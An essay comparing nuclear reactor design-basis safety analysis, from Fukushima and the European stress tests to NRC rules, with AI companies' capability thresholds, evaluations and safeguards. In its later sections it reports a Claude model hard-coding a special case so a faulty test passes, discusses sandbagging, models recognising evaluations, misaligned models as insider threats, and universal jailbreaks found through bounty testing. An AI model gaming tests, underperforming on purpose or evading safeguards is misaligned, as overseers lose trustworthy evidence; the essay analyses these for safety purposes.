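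The earthquake cut all outside power to the plant. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started at all six units, as designed. About 40 minutes later the first large wave arrived. Miller and colleagues put the tsunami's height at over 14 metres, about 8 metres above what the plant could withstand.

The plant's design included several protections, but the water disabled many of them together. It stopped the generators. It damaged the switchgear and wiring that distribute electricity inside the plant, so workers could not fully use outside power even after they had restored a line to the site. It knocked out batteries or their circuits, which left operators without readings of pressure, temperature and water level. The reactors could no longer send their heat to the sea. Meanwhile, the National Research Council reports, crews at several damaged units were competing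 for the same equipment and staff.

Cooling lasted for several hours in Unit 1, about 36 hours in Unit 3 and about 71 hours in Unit 2. The gap between Units 1 and 2 seems to have been partly luck. In both, the loss of battery power triggered a fail-safe signal to close valves in a cooling system, while the loss of alternating current stopped the motors that moved those valves. Unit 1's valves closed before their motors lost power, but Unit 2's motors lost power first, so its valves stayed open. The National Research Council attributes the different outcomes to small differences in the timing of the power failures. Cooling did not last long enough in either unit, because Units 1 to 4 went without alternating current for many days.

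One air-cooled generator survived at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 6, and operators connected it to Unit 5 as well and brought both reactors safely to a cold shutdown. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, met a wave of about 13 metres that stayed below the level of the main site. It kept one of its five outside power lines and three generators. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to this contrast between plants hit by waves of roughly the same height. In the terms of *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks*, Fukushima Daiichi had enough margin against shaking but a large cliff edge for tsunamis. The water rose above the ground level of the turbine hall and came in through the truck entrance.

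Fukushima is mixed evidence for the attention claim. Tsunamis were on the list, but the assumed height was too low, and TEPCO kept it despite several warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, argued that the plant would have withstood the wave if TEPCO had upgraded its design to state-of-the-art standards. On that view, a well-maintained list would have been enough to prevent the accident.

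The events after the wave fit the claim better. Operators lacked adequate procedures and training for a long loss of both alternating current and battery power. Such preparation would have been useful whatever caused the loss, so recognizing its value did not require a correct tsunami forecast.

### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the accident, the leaders of the European Union's member states called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the EU. Western European regulators drafted a method and, according to France's regulator, ASN, had an agreement with the European Commission by 25 May. The Belgian regulator's version, AFCN's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), sets out the full method and adds terrorist attacks and other human causes.

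In a stress test, the analyst assumes that the plant loses one protection after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss", until none is left. A licensing analyst instead assumes a listed accident plus certain failures and shows that the remaining equipment can handle the accident. The stress test starts from the least favourable state in which the plant may legally operate, and it covers all the reactors on a site together wherever the same event could plausibly disable them all. For severe accidents, the stress-test analyst may count on equipment without a formal safety classification, which a licensing analyst may not.

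At the coastal plant with the 6-metre wall, the analysts would first explain why the design basis assumes a 5-metre flood and check that the plant as built matches its documents. They would then raise the assumed water level until severe fuel damage became unavoidable, noting which rooms and equipment flood first.

Next, the analysts would assume that the plant had lost electricity, regardless of the cause. They would start with a loss of the grid lasting several days, with no heavy equipment able to reach the site for 72 hours and light portable equipment able to arrive only after 24. They would then assume that the ordinary backup generators had failed too, followed by any backup of a different type. They would do the same with the ultimate heat sink, the sea or river that absorbs the plant's heat, and then assume the loss of both power and heat sink. At each stage they would record the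 coping time, look for cliff edges and propose changes. In the last part of the test, they would start from a loss of cooling, follow the accident through damaged fuel to a breached containment, and assess what the staff could still do.

The table gives invented results for the coastal plant.

| Condition | What still works | Time before fuel damage |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of 5.9 metres | Grid, generators and batteries | No limit while supplies last |
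| Flood of 6.1 metres, with the grid down | Batteries and a steam-driven pump | 10 hours |
| Flood of 7 metres, which also reaches the battery room | Nothing | 2 hours |
| Grid and generators lost for any other reason | Batteries and a steam-driven pump | 10 hours |

Besides the cliff edge at the top of the wall, the analysts have found another at the battery-room door, somewhere below 7 metres. If a portable generator needs 24 hours to reach the site, a coping time of 10 hours is 14 hours too short. The owner could keep a generator on higher ground, install larger batteries, or plan which equipment to switch off to make the batteries last longer.

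The fourth row applies to the burst water main behind the wall, which nobody at the coastal plant had thought of. The analysts still have not thought of it, but they have worked out how long the plant would last without its generators, because they assumed that loss without requiring a cause.

All 15 EU countries with reactors took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Compilation of recommendations and suggestions* (ENSREG, 2012). EUbusiness (2011) counted 143 reactors in the EU alone. Operators had to submit their final assessments by the end of October 2011, and national regulators had to submit their reports by the end of December. Experts from other countries reviewed the reports until April 2012. Where there was no time for an engineering study of a scenario outside the design, AFCN allowed operators to rely on engineering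 judgement.

The reviewers recommended that countries re-examine natural hazards at least every ten years and urgently carry out known improvements to containments. They listed other possible measures, including mobile pumps and generators stored where an extreme event would not reach them, better batteries, hardened emergency systems, and enough staff and supplies for accidents at every reactor on a site. Some countries had already decided on or installed such measures. Each national regulator then drew up an action plan. The follow-up lasted more than a decade, and ENSREG lists a status report from 2023. Armenia, Belarus and Türkiye have also carried out assessments based on the European model.

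The reviewers were less happy with the exercise's central calculation. They found a "lack of consistency" in how countries assessed natural hazards, and difficulties in assessing cliff edges and margins beyond the design basis. The EU had set no common figure for how far past the design basis a plant had to be tested, on the reasonable ground that earthquake risk varies from place to place. But the reviewers also had to ask regulators to consider analysing steadily rising flood levels, "as required by the initial ENSREG specification". Some operators had evidently not done this analysis properly, although it was the step that most clearly distinguished a stress test from a licensing analysis.

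Critics objected to the scope of the European stress tests. The tests had two starting events, earthquake and flooding, as World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* reported, and a separate group dealt with terrorism. Extreme weather was added by the time of the peer review. Greenpeace (2012) complained that the tests ignored ageing equipment and design faults. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, said the draft would yield "nearly no information" about the many other scenarios that could disable the same safety systems. ENSREG's compilation describes the topics as "directly derived" from the preliminary lessons of Fukushima.

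The critics were right about the origin of the tests but only partly right about what analysts could learn from them. An analyst who assumes a loss of power learns how long the plant will last after any event that causes it, including events nobody has named, but not how many such events there are or how likely they are, which was the Greens' point.

The test is also limited by what regulators chose to remove. They chose electricity and the heat sink because Fukushima had lost both. Three Mile Island had electricity and working pumps, but its operators turned the pumps down, and removing power and the heat sink would not have revealed that danger. The last part of the test comes closer because it starts from a loss of cooling, but it covers how to manage the accident, not why a well-trained crew might cause one.

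### The American "patchwork"

In the United States, Miller and colleagues concluded in July 2011 that an accident like Fukushima was unlikely there and that the country's reactors could safely keep running. But they wrote that decades of additions to the rules had left a "patchwork of regulatory requirements and other safety initiatives", which owners and inspectors did not all treat with the same care. They called the NRC's approach incomplete without a strong programme for dealing with the unexpected. The industry's own safety body, INPO (2012), similarly wrote that better performance had produced great confidence about the anticipated accidents, but that Fukushima revealed a need to prepare for others too.

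The task force's first recommendation was to collect the scattered rules into a new category of "extended design-basis" requirements with its own quality standards. Probabilistic risk assessment would help decide what belonged there. The ordinary design basis would cover events above a certain frequency under strict standards, and the new category would cover rarer events that still mattered.

For blackouts, the task force proposed three stages. A plant would first have to last 8 hours with as little work by operators as possible. It would then have to last until at least 72 hours after the blackout began, using portable equipment kept on site and protected from the kind of disaster that would make it necessary. After that, equipment brought from elsewhere would keep the fuel cool indefinitely.

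The NRC's staff later developed the first recommendation into a proposed "design-basis extension" category. The commissioners declined to create it and kept the existing framework. But the NRC did ask owners to inspect their protection against earthquakes and floods and to reassess both hazards with current information. It also ordered them to prepare for an indefinite loss of permanent power supplies. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX, which uses both installed and portable equipment.

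The National Research Council welcomed these measures but described the hazard reviews as one-time efforts directed at two hazards. It wanted a broader search that included hazards such as solar storms, one of which collapsed Quebec's power grid in 1989. It also found that FLEX did not specifically address protecting a plant's batteries. The basic plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania assumed that the batteries would be available, although losing them had helped make the Fukushima accident so hard to manage.

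The cost test for enhancements also mattered when the NRC's staff studied whether reactors with containments like those at Fukushima should have filtered vents, which let out pressure while holding back much of the radioactive material. In the quantitative analysis, the cost exceeded the benefit. The National Research Council noted that Fukushima would probably cost about 33 times as much as the hypothetical accident in that calculation. Much of the difference came from assumptions about the plant, its location and the course of the accident, so the factor of 33 does not prove that the vents were worth buying, but it shows how heavily protection against accidents outside the list can depend on an estimate that few people outside the agency will ever examine.

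In 2019 the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule on the mitigation of beyond-design-basis events. Each plant must have strategies for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to its heat sink at the same time. The staff had wanted owners to protect the emergency equipment against the newly reassessed earthquake and flood hazards. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, and the majority preferred to deal with the new hazard estimates plant by plant. The final rule requires reasonable protection against natural events of the size assumed in the plant's design basis.

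At the coastal plant, the rule would require the owner to have portable pumps for a flood worse than 5 metres, but would allow them to be kept in a building that only has to survive a 5-metre flood. An owner who followed the rule exactly could therefore lose the pumps in the kind of flood they were meant for, unless the owner also took the precaution of storing them on a hill.

Regulators can also remove such additions. In December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for its rule on aircraft crashes, as reported in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much wider revision of reactor licensing, which its chairman said would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal moves partly away from fixed lists by offering more risk-informed alternatives to traditional safety analysis, but it also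 reduces the demands on owners in other respects.

### Does the accident record discredit the list?

The National Research Council found that accidents beyond the design basis dominate the risk of core damage. Its committee called current approaches to regulation, traditionally based on concepts such as the design-basis accident, "clearly inadequate for preventing core-melt accidents". The committee classed all three of the best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as beyond the design basis.

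But even with a good list, most of the remaining risk would come from unlisted accidents. As an invented example, suppose that without special protection, listed accidents would damage a core once in 100 reactor-years and unlisted ones once in 10,000. The table compares two plants that differ only in how well they handle the listed accidents.

| | Core damage from listed accidents, per reactor-year | Core damage from unlisted accidents, per reactor-year | Total | Unlisted share |
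|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good protection, which stops 999 in 1,000 listed accidents | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 91% |
| Poor protection, which stops 9 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9% |

Unlisted accidents account for most of the risk at the plant with good protection, but that plant is ten times safer than the other. Judging the lists only by the share of risk from unlisted accidents would therefore favor the more dangerous plant.

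A plant must by definition withstand every accident on its design-basis list, so a core melt usually counts as beyond the design basis, even if it began with a small leak that was on the list, as at Three Mile Island.

The total frequency of core damage is a better measure of a list than the share that comes from unlisted accidents. Another better measure is how easily people could have prevented those accidents, and by that measure the record since 1979 is evidence against relying on a list alone. People could have found and corrected several faults at moderate cost: blackout guidance left out floods, emergency equipment was protected only against the previous disaster, and crews had no training for a long loss of power. The list was still useful at Fukushima, where the emergency generators started after the earthquake because designers had planned for a loss of outside power.

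The committee recommended fuller use of probabilistic risk assessment, extended to extreme natural events, accidents at several reactors together and people's behaviour under pressure. Such an assessment can uncover fairly common failures that a licensing review misses, but the committee acknowledged that the results depend on experts recognising the relevant dangers. To predict what happened in Unit 1, an analyst would have had to consider whether a valve would finish closing before its power supply failed. A stress test that assumed the cooling system had stopped would also have missed the cause, but operators would have learned from it how many hours they had.

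## 2023 to 2025: AI threat lists and thresholds set beside a reactor's design basis

Nuclear regulators added to their rules over decades, often after an accident, while AI companies wrote most of their equivalents in about two years. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to adopt one. The version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and four more joined them later.

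Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the numbered biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the original tiers. ASL-1 was for chess programs and other narrow systems, and ASL-2 was for the large language models of 2023. ASL-3 was for future models that could make bioterrorism or cyberattacks substantially easier or act with some autonomy. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below.

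According to the summary in *Dangerous-Capability Evals*, Google DeepMind's researchers ran an early evaluation suite on Gemini 1.0 that tested persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and the model's reasoning about itself. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Gemini 1.0 is now far behind current models, so the choice of tests matters more than the scores. The four categories included persuasion but not biological weapons, which most companies had on their threat lists by 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework that year, while the third version of Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation.

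Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, make the comparison with reactors directly in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They suggest that design-basis events could help AI developers get from a few illustrative scenarios to a sufficient set, in which each event would be a justified worst case that stands in for many milder ones. Bloomfield and Rushby do not follow the developers' procedure from start to finish, but the procedure's main steps all have recognisable counterparts in reactor licensing.

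### Choosing the scenarios

Reactor designers had to plan for accidents that experts found credible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April 2025, has five criteria for what it calls a tracked category, a type of capability that the company measures before major releases and prepares safeguards for. The risk that the capability creates must be:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
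- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

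Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI based the criteria partly on Meta's. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta explains that it starts from catastrophic outcomes to concentrate on the most urgent ones instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". This narrow focus is defensible, since no company can study everything. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends starting with a limited number of defined scenarios, because modeling every possible one would be extremely difficult.

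OpenAI's criteria require a tracked risk to be measurable, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to test cannot become a tracked category, however serious it might be. The reactor rules have no close counterpart to this requirement. The AEC kept the large pipe break on its list while engineers were still arguing about how to calculate it.

OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a second group, called research categories. In 2025 there were five:

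- long-range autonomy, meaning long sequences of harmful action without human direction
- sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor performance on a test
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI promised to develop threat scenarios and tests for all five research categories. It moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked group partly because much of the necessary information is classified, so researchers cannot study the subject fully in the open. The arrangement resembles the "extended design-basis" category that the NRC's task force proposed after Fukushima. Some research categories can also affect a release. For example, a model with High capability in any tracked category needs a report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

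Developers choose cyber scenarios in much the same way. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests starting with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Planners can look for precedents such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. The maximum credible accident came from similar reasoning.

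### Turning a scenario into a threshold

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each one. Researchers then design evaluations to detect when a model is getting close, according to the company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper adds that developers can do this for current and near-future models but will find it hard to anticipate suitable precautions for capabilities far beyond them, so the company expects the thresholds to change.

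OpenAI sets two thresholds in each tracked category. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. In 2025 the company had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical capability, and it committed to halting further development at that level until it had.

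*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats these thresholds as risk acceptance criteria that define when a risky activity may go ahead, either because the model is below the threshold or because its developer has added adequate protection. A reactor's acceptance criteria do a similar job but are easier to apply, because an analyst can compare a calculated temperature with a fixed limit. In 2025, applying Anthropic's biological threshold required someone to judge how much help was significant, because a model reached it if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education who wanted to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

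Anthropic made that decision for one of its tests by measuring uplift as a ratio:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. These figures described assistance with a real attack. Anthropic used similar figures for a written planning exercise, where success is much easier, and called this choice conservative.

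The result also depends on what "without the model" means. OpenAI compares its biological results with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used those of 2023. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that many frameworks instead compare a new model with other recent AI systems, which can make growing danger look like normal progress. Suppose, for example, that each of five successive models gives an attacker 1.3 times as much help as the last. No model comes near the limit of 2.8 when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth gives about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) as much help as the starting point.

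### Testing Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document reporting a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic published enough of its biological tests to show how a threshold works in practice.

At this stage, the testers worry most about under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything the model can do. A model may refuse a question it could answer, or fail at a task it could finish with better tools. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest settings, using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available software for helping it with long tasks. It still regards any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

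The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. A developer can show that a new model is weaker than an old one already judged safe. It can test whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much the model helps. Methods later in this list usually require more resources and can give stronger evidence.

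Anthropic used tests of several kinds. The table gives the main ones for the ASL-3 biological threshold.

| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 | Below the lower limit |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | Above the upper limit |
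| Second long virology task | Same limits | 72% | Between the limits |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above it | Over the limit, as the previous model had been |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on at least 27 | 17 | Below the limit |
| Design viable virus fragments that also evade DNA suppliers' screening | Do both for at least one pathogen | Did one or the other, never both | Below the limit |
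| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Below the limit |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude averaged 25% and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

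The ratio is less exact than it looks, because Anthropic reported both averages with a range of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a span that includes both limits. The uplift also could not have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because when the group without the model scores 25%, even a perfect score from the other group gives an uplift of only 4. The trial could therefore only support a finding that the risk was acceptable or leave the question open.

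A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 five attempts at each virology task. On a separate set of creative biology questions, the model scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That assumption is reasonable for a novice but less so for an expert.

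Measures meant to be pessimistic can also fail. Anthropic removed the safety training from the models it tested on the first virology task so that refusals would not hide their abilities, but the finished models, which had the training, did better. Anthropic had already acknowledged, in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

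The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic.

### Deciding what to do with the result

Anthropic's planning trial produced a result of 2.53, which was below its lower limit. A reactor analysis with a result slightly below a limit would pass, but Anthropic judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the ASL-3 capability. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy applies stronger protections both to a model that has reached the threshold and to one not yet shown to be far enough below it. The first long virology task also supported Anthropic's judgment, as did reports from outside experts, who had found substantially greater risk in parts of the route to a weapon.

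Anthropic used the same freedom to weigh the evidence in the other direction for Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores were too high to rule the capability out, which required a score below 50%, and fell in a middle range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic also had the lower uplift result and an expert review that found the model similar to its predecessor, and it released Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 protections. The decision may well have been right, but nobody could have predicted from the limits alone how Anthropic would treat either model.

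Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections added for Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Slower systems looked for misuse afterwards. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its network and required two people to authorise some actions. It called the step precautionary and said it might withdraw the protections if further testing showed the model did not need them.

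OpenAI's process is more formal. Its staff first run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

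By 2026 the difficult question in biology was whether models had reached the higher capability thresholds. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known weapons and kept ASL-3 protections on it, but judged that it had not reached the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published a month earlier, had called the same judgement much less clear for those models than for previous ones. OpenAI likewise found that its biology model, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, had High but not Critical capability.

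### Where the comparison holds

The procedures have the same basic parts.

| | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Accidents that experts find credible | Capabilities with a plausible path to severe harm |
| Example of a limit | Fuel cladding no hotter than 2,200°F | Uplift no greater than 2.8 |
| Pessimistic assumption | The most important remaining pump fails | The attacker gets a model that does not refuse |
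| Permission | A regulator grants a licence | The company's leadership approves release |

The case of Claude Opus 4 gives the certification claim some support, because the evaluations affected which protections Anthropic used, though they did not stop the release. Anthropic had begun preparing ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model would need them, so it could respond to an unclear result more easily than a company with nothing ready. A reactor owner who gets an unfavourable result after construction has fewer options.

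The resemblance is weaker in four respects, and they affect how much reassurance a good result can give.

### A hazard that may be absent

A reactor's owner must analyze emergency cooling even if the pipes seem too strong to break. However, an AI developer whose evaluations find that a model is not dangerous does not need to show that stronger safeguards would hold.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release in the tracked areas. For the coastal plant, this would be like leaving out the flood wall because a survey had found the sea too far away to reach it. That reasoning holds as long as the survey is accurate. But each more capable model reduces the margin of safety, so someone has to repeat the capability evaluations before every release.

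The difference has narrowed as models have crossed thresholds. Once a developer accepts that a model could help someone make a known biological weapon, it must rely on safeguards, and the evidence that matters is about whether they work. The Frontier Model Forum's account of capability assessments excludes safeguard testing. Comparing only those assessments with a reactor's safety analysis would therefore omit safeguard testing, the part of AI evaluation that most resembles that analysis.

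### No equivalent of the largest pipe

The largest possible break in a pipe is one that severs it completely. Engineers know the pipe's diameter and how much heat the fuel can give off, so they can calculate a case that bounds many smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that events vary along many dimensions and that for AI applications "it may be difficult to enumerate a set with adequate coverage".

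Ee and colleagues went further in 2023, concluding that nuclear safety offers useful principles for AI, such as keeping layers of defence independent, but is a poor model to copy directly. Power reactors come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs, and their serious accidents tend to follow the same course, from a melting core to the spread of radioactive material. AI systems have many more possible designs and ways to fail. Engineers can also estimate failure rates more easily for hardware than for software. Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a model, where defenders also face changing systems and determined opponents.

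The two kinds of analysis also tend to err in opposite directions. The emergency-cooling rule requires analysts to overstate the reactor's heat by fixed factors, so the real accident should be milder than the calculated one. A capability evaluation shows what testers managed to get a model to do, and an attacker may get it to do more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safeguards must protect against more capability than testers demonstrated, though nobody can be sure how much more.

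Anthropic tried to include such a margin in its first policy. Its evaluations were meant to leave a "6x scaling buffer", so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a roughly sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

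Nuclear engineers cannot use physics to put a tight bound on every hazard either. Japan's official hazard map, for example, badly underestimated the 2011 earthquake, and the design-basis method had its worst failure with the tsunami that followed. An AI threat scenario is more like a design-basis tsunami than a design-basis pipe break, because experts have to infer the worst case from a short record and incomplete theory.

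### A test that the model may recognise

An AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas fuel cladding reacts with steam at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could often tell evaluations from real use even when it did not say so. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

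A test result can still be valid if the model recognizes that it is being tested. The result would be misleading if the model deliberately did worse on a test of dangerous abilities, because every pessimistic assumption about tools and settings depends on the model trying. OpenAI lists two responses to this behavior, known as sandbagging: draw out the hidden ability, or replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate. The second would bring the method closer to reactor analysis, but it requires some basis for choosing the estimate.

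Claude Opus 4's system card contains a small example of how a passed test can mislead. A user asked the model to improve software that checks version numbers, but one of the tests wrongly expected the program to reject a valid number. Claude added code that checked which test was running and produced the expected error only for that one. It described the code as a workaround and was not hiding any ability, but anyone who read only the test result would have thought the program worked as intended.

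### Who writes the list

A regulator decides which accidents a reactor's owner must analyse and what counts as passing, while AI developers mostly decide such things for themselves. The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both call for thresholds but let developers define them.

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that one company's precautions achieve less when a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Reactor owners have no similar option to weaken a protection, such as a flood wall, because another plant lacks it.

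Nuclear history is a reason not to exaggerate this difference, since TEPCO chose its own design-basis tsunami and kept the figure too low despite several warnings, and the NRC did not lengthen its list after Three Mile Island. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including a full rewrite in February 2026. A company that controls its own list can quickly correct mistakes or make the list less demanding, and outsiders may have trouble telling which it has done.

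### Planning for an attacker

Unlike a flood or a pipe break, biological and cyber misuse involves someone who wants the protections to fail and can look for their weakest point. For sabotage and theft, the nuclear industry uses a different concept, the design-basis threat, which specifies the attacker that protections must be able to defeat. At the coastal plant, it might be five armed intruders with help from one employee. The owner would then need enough guards and barriers to stop those six people, but not an army. Bloomfield and Rushby introduce the design-basis threat as a generalisation of the design-basis event to security.

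This describes many AI threat scenarios better than a postulated accident does. Anthropic's ASL-3 biological threshold concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, while its ASL-4 scenario concerned state programmes with moderate resources. Microsoft also distinguishes attackers by skill. According to the text that METR reproduces, Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful uplift to someone of medium skill making a known weapon, or to an expert making a new one.

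Developers' descriptions of attackers are often incomplete. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collected what the twelve developers with published policies had written about attackers. Most of the explicit descriptions concerned chemical and biological weapons, with much less on radiological and nuclear ones, and some developers discussed a risk without describing who would cause it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives the example of a threshold that refers to automated attacks on well-defended targets without stating whether a novice or an expert is using the model. Evaluators who assume a novice could underestimate the danger from an expert.

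Specifying an attacker also makes it easier to see what a developer has decided not to defend against. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about the security standard for ASL-3 models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Claude Opus 4, the first model released under the standard, came out the same month. Whether or not the change was sensible, it weakened the design-basis threat, which readers could see because Anthropic had published both the description of the attacker and the change.

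The concept works less well for dangers without an outside attacker, such as a model that acts against its developer's wishes or speeds up AI research until no one can supervise it. A developer could treat the model itself as the attacker, as if it were a disloyal employee. OpenAI's framework moves in this direction by asking for separate safeguards against a misaligned model, including oversight of its actions and limits on what it can access. But this attacker's skill would change with every new model, and evaluators find that skill hard to bound.

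An attacker whom one AI model refuses to help can also try another, whereas guards at a nuclear plant protect its material regardless of security at other plants. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards varied greatly between companies and types of risk, and that testers could get past some of them quickly and cheaply. A single developer's design-basis threat therefore limits what people can do with its own models, but only partly limits the harm to the public.

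### Tests of safeguards

The closest counterpart to a reactor's accident analysis is a test that assumes a dangerous model and a determined user, then checks whether the safeguards stop the user from getting help. In such tests, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections. It was most concerned about those that could extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

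Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put its new classifiers in front of an older model and offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak. This and other attempts to break the system revealed a small number of potentially effective methods. Anthropic identified ways to fix these weaknesses, continued the rewards after release, and planned to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks. The safeguards need constant repair because people keep looking for ways around them.

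OpenAI's Safeguards Report comes even closer to a licensing analysis. OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could arise in a particular release and matches each with safeguards. For each safeguard, it chooses a measure of effectiveness and a level that the safeguard must reach. This level is an acceptance criterion in the nuclear sense because it applies to the protection, not the hazard. OpenAI also refers to outside "stress testing" of safeguards. This can mean trying to defeat them under the listed threat scenario, whereas the European regulators used the term for going beyond the listed conditions until the plant failed.

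Anthropic's later releases show more clearly that permission applies to a model together with its safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable was available for general use with additional protections for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos had a different level of safeguards. A test of the underlying model's abilities could not distinguish between them. They were treated differently because of their protections and who would be using them.

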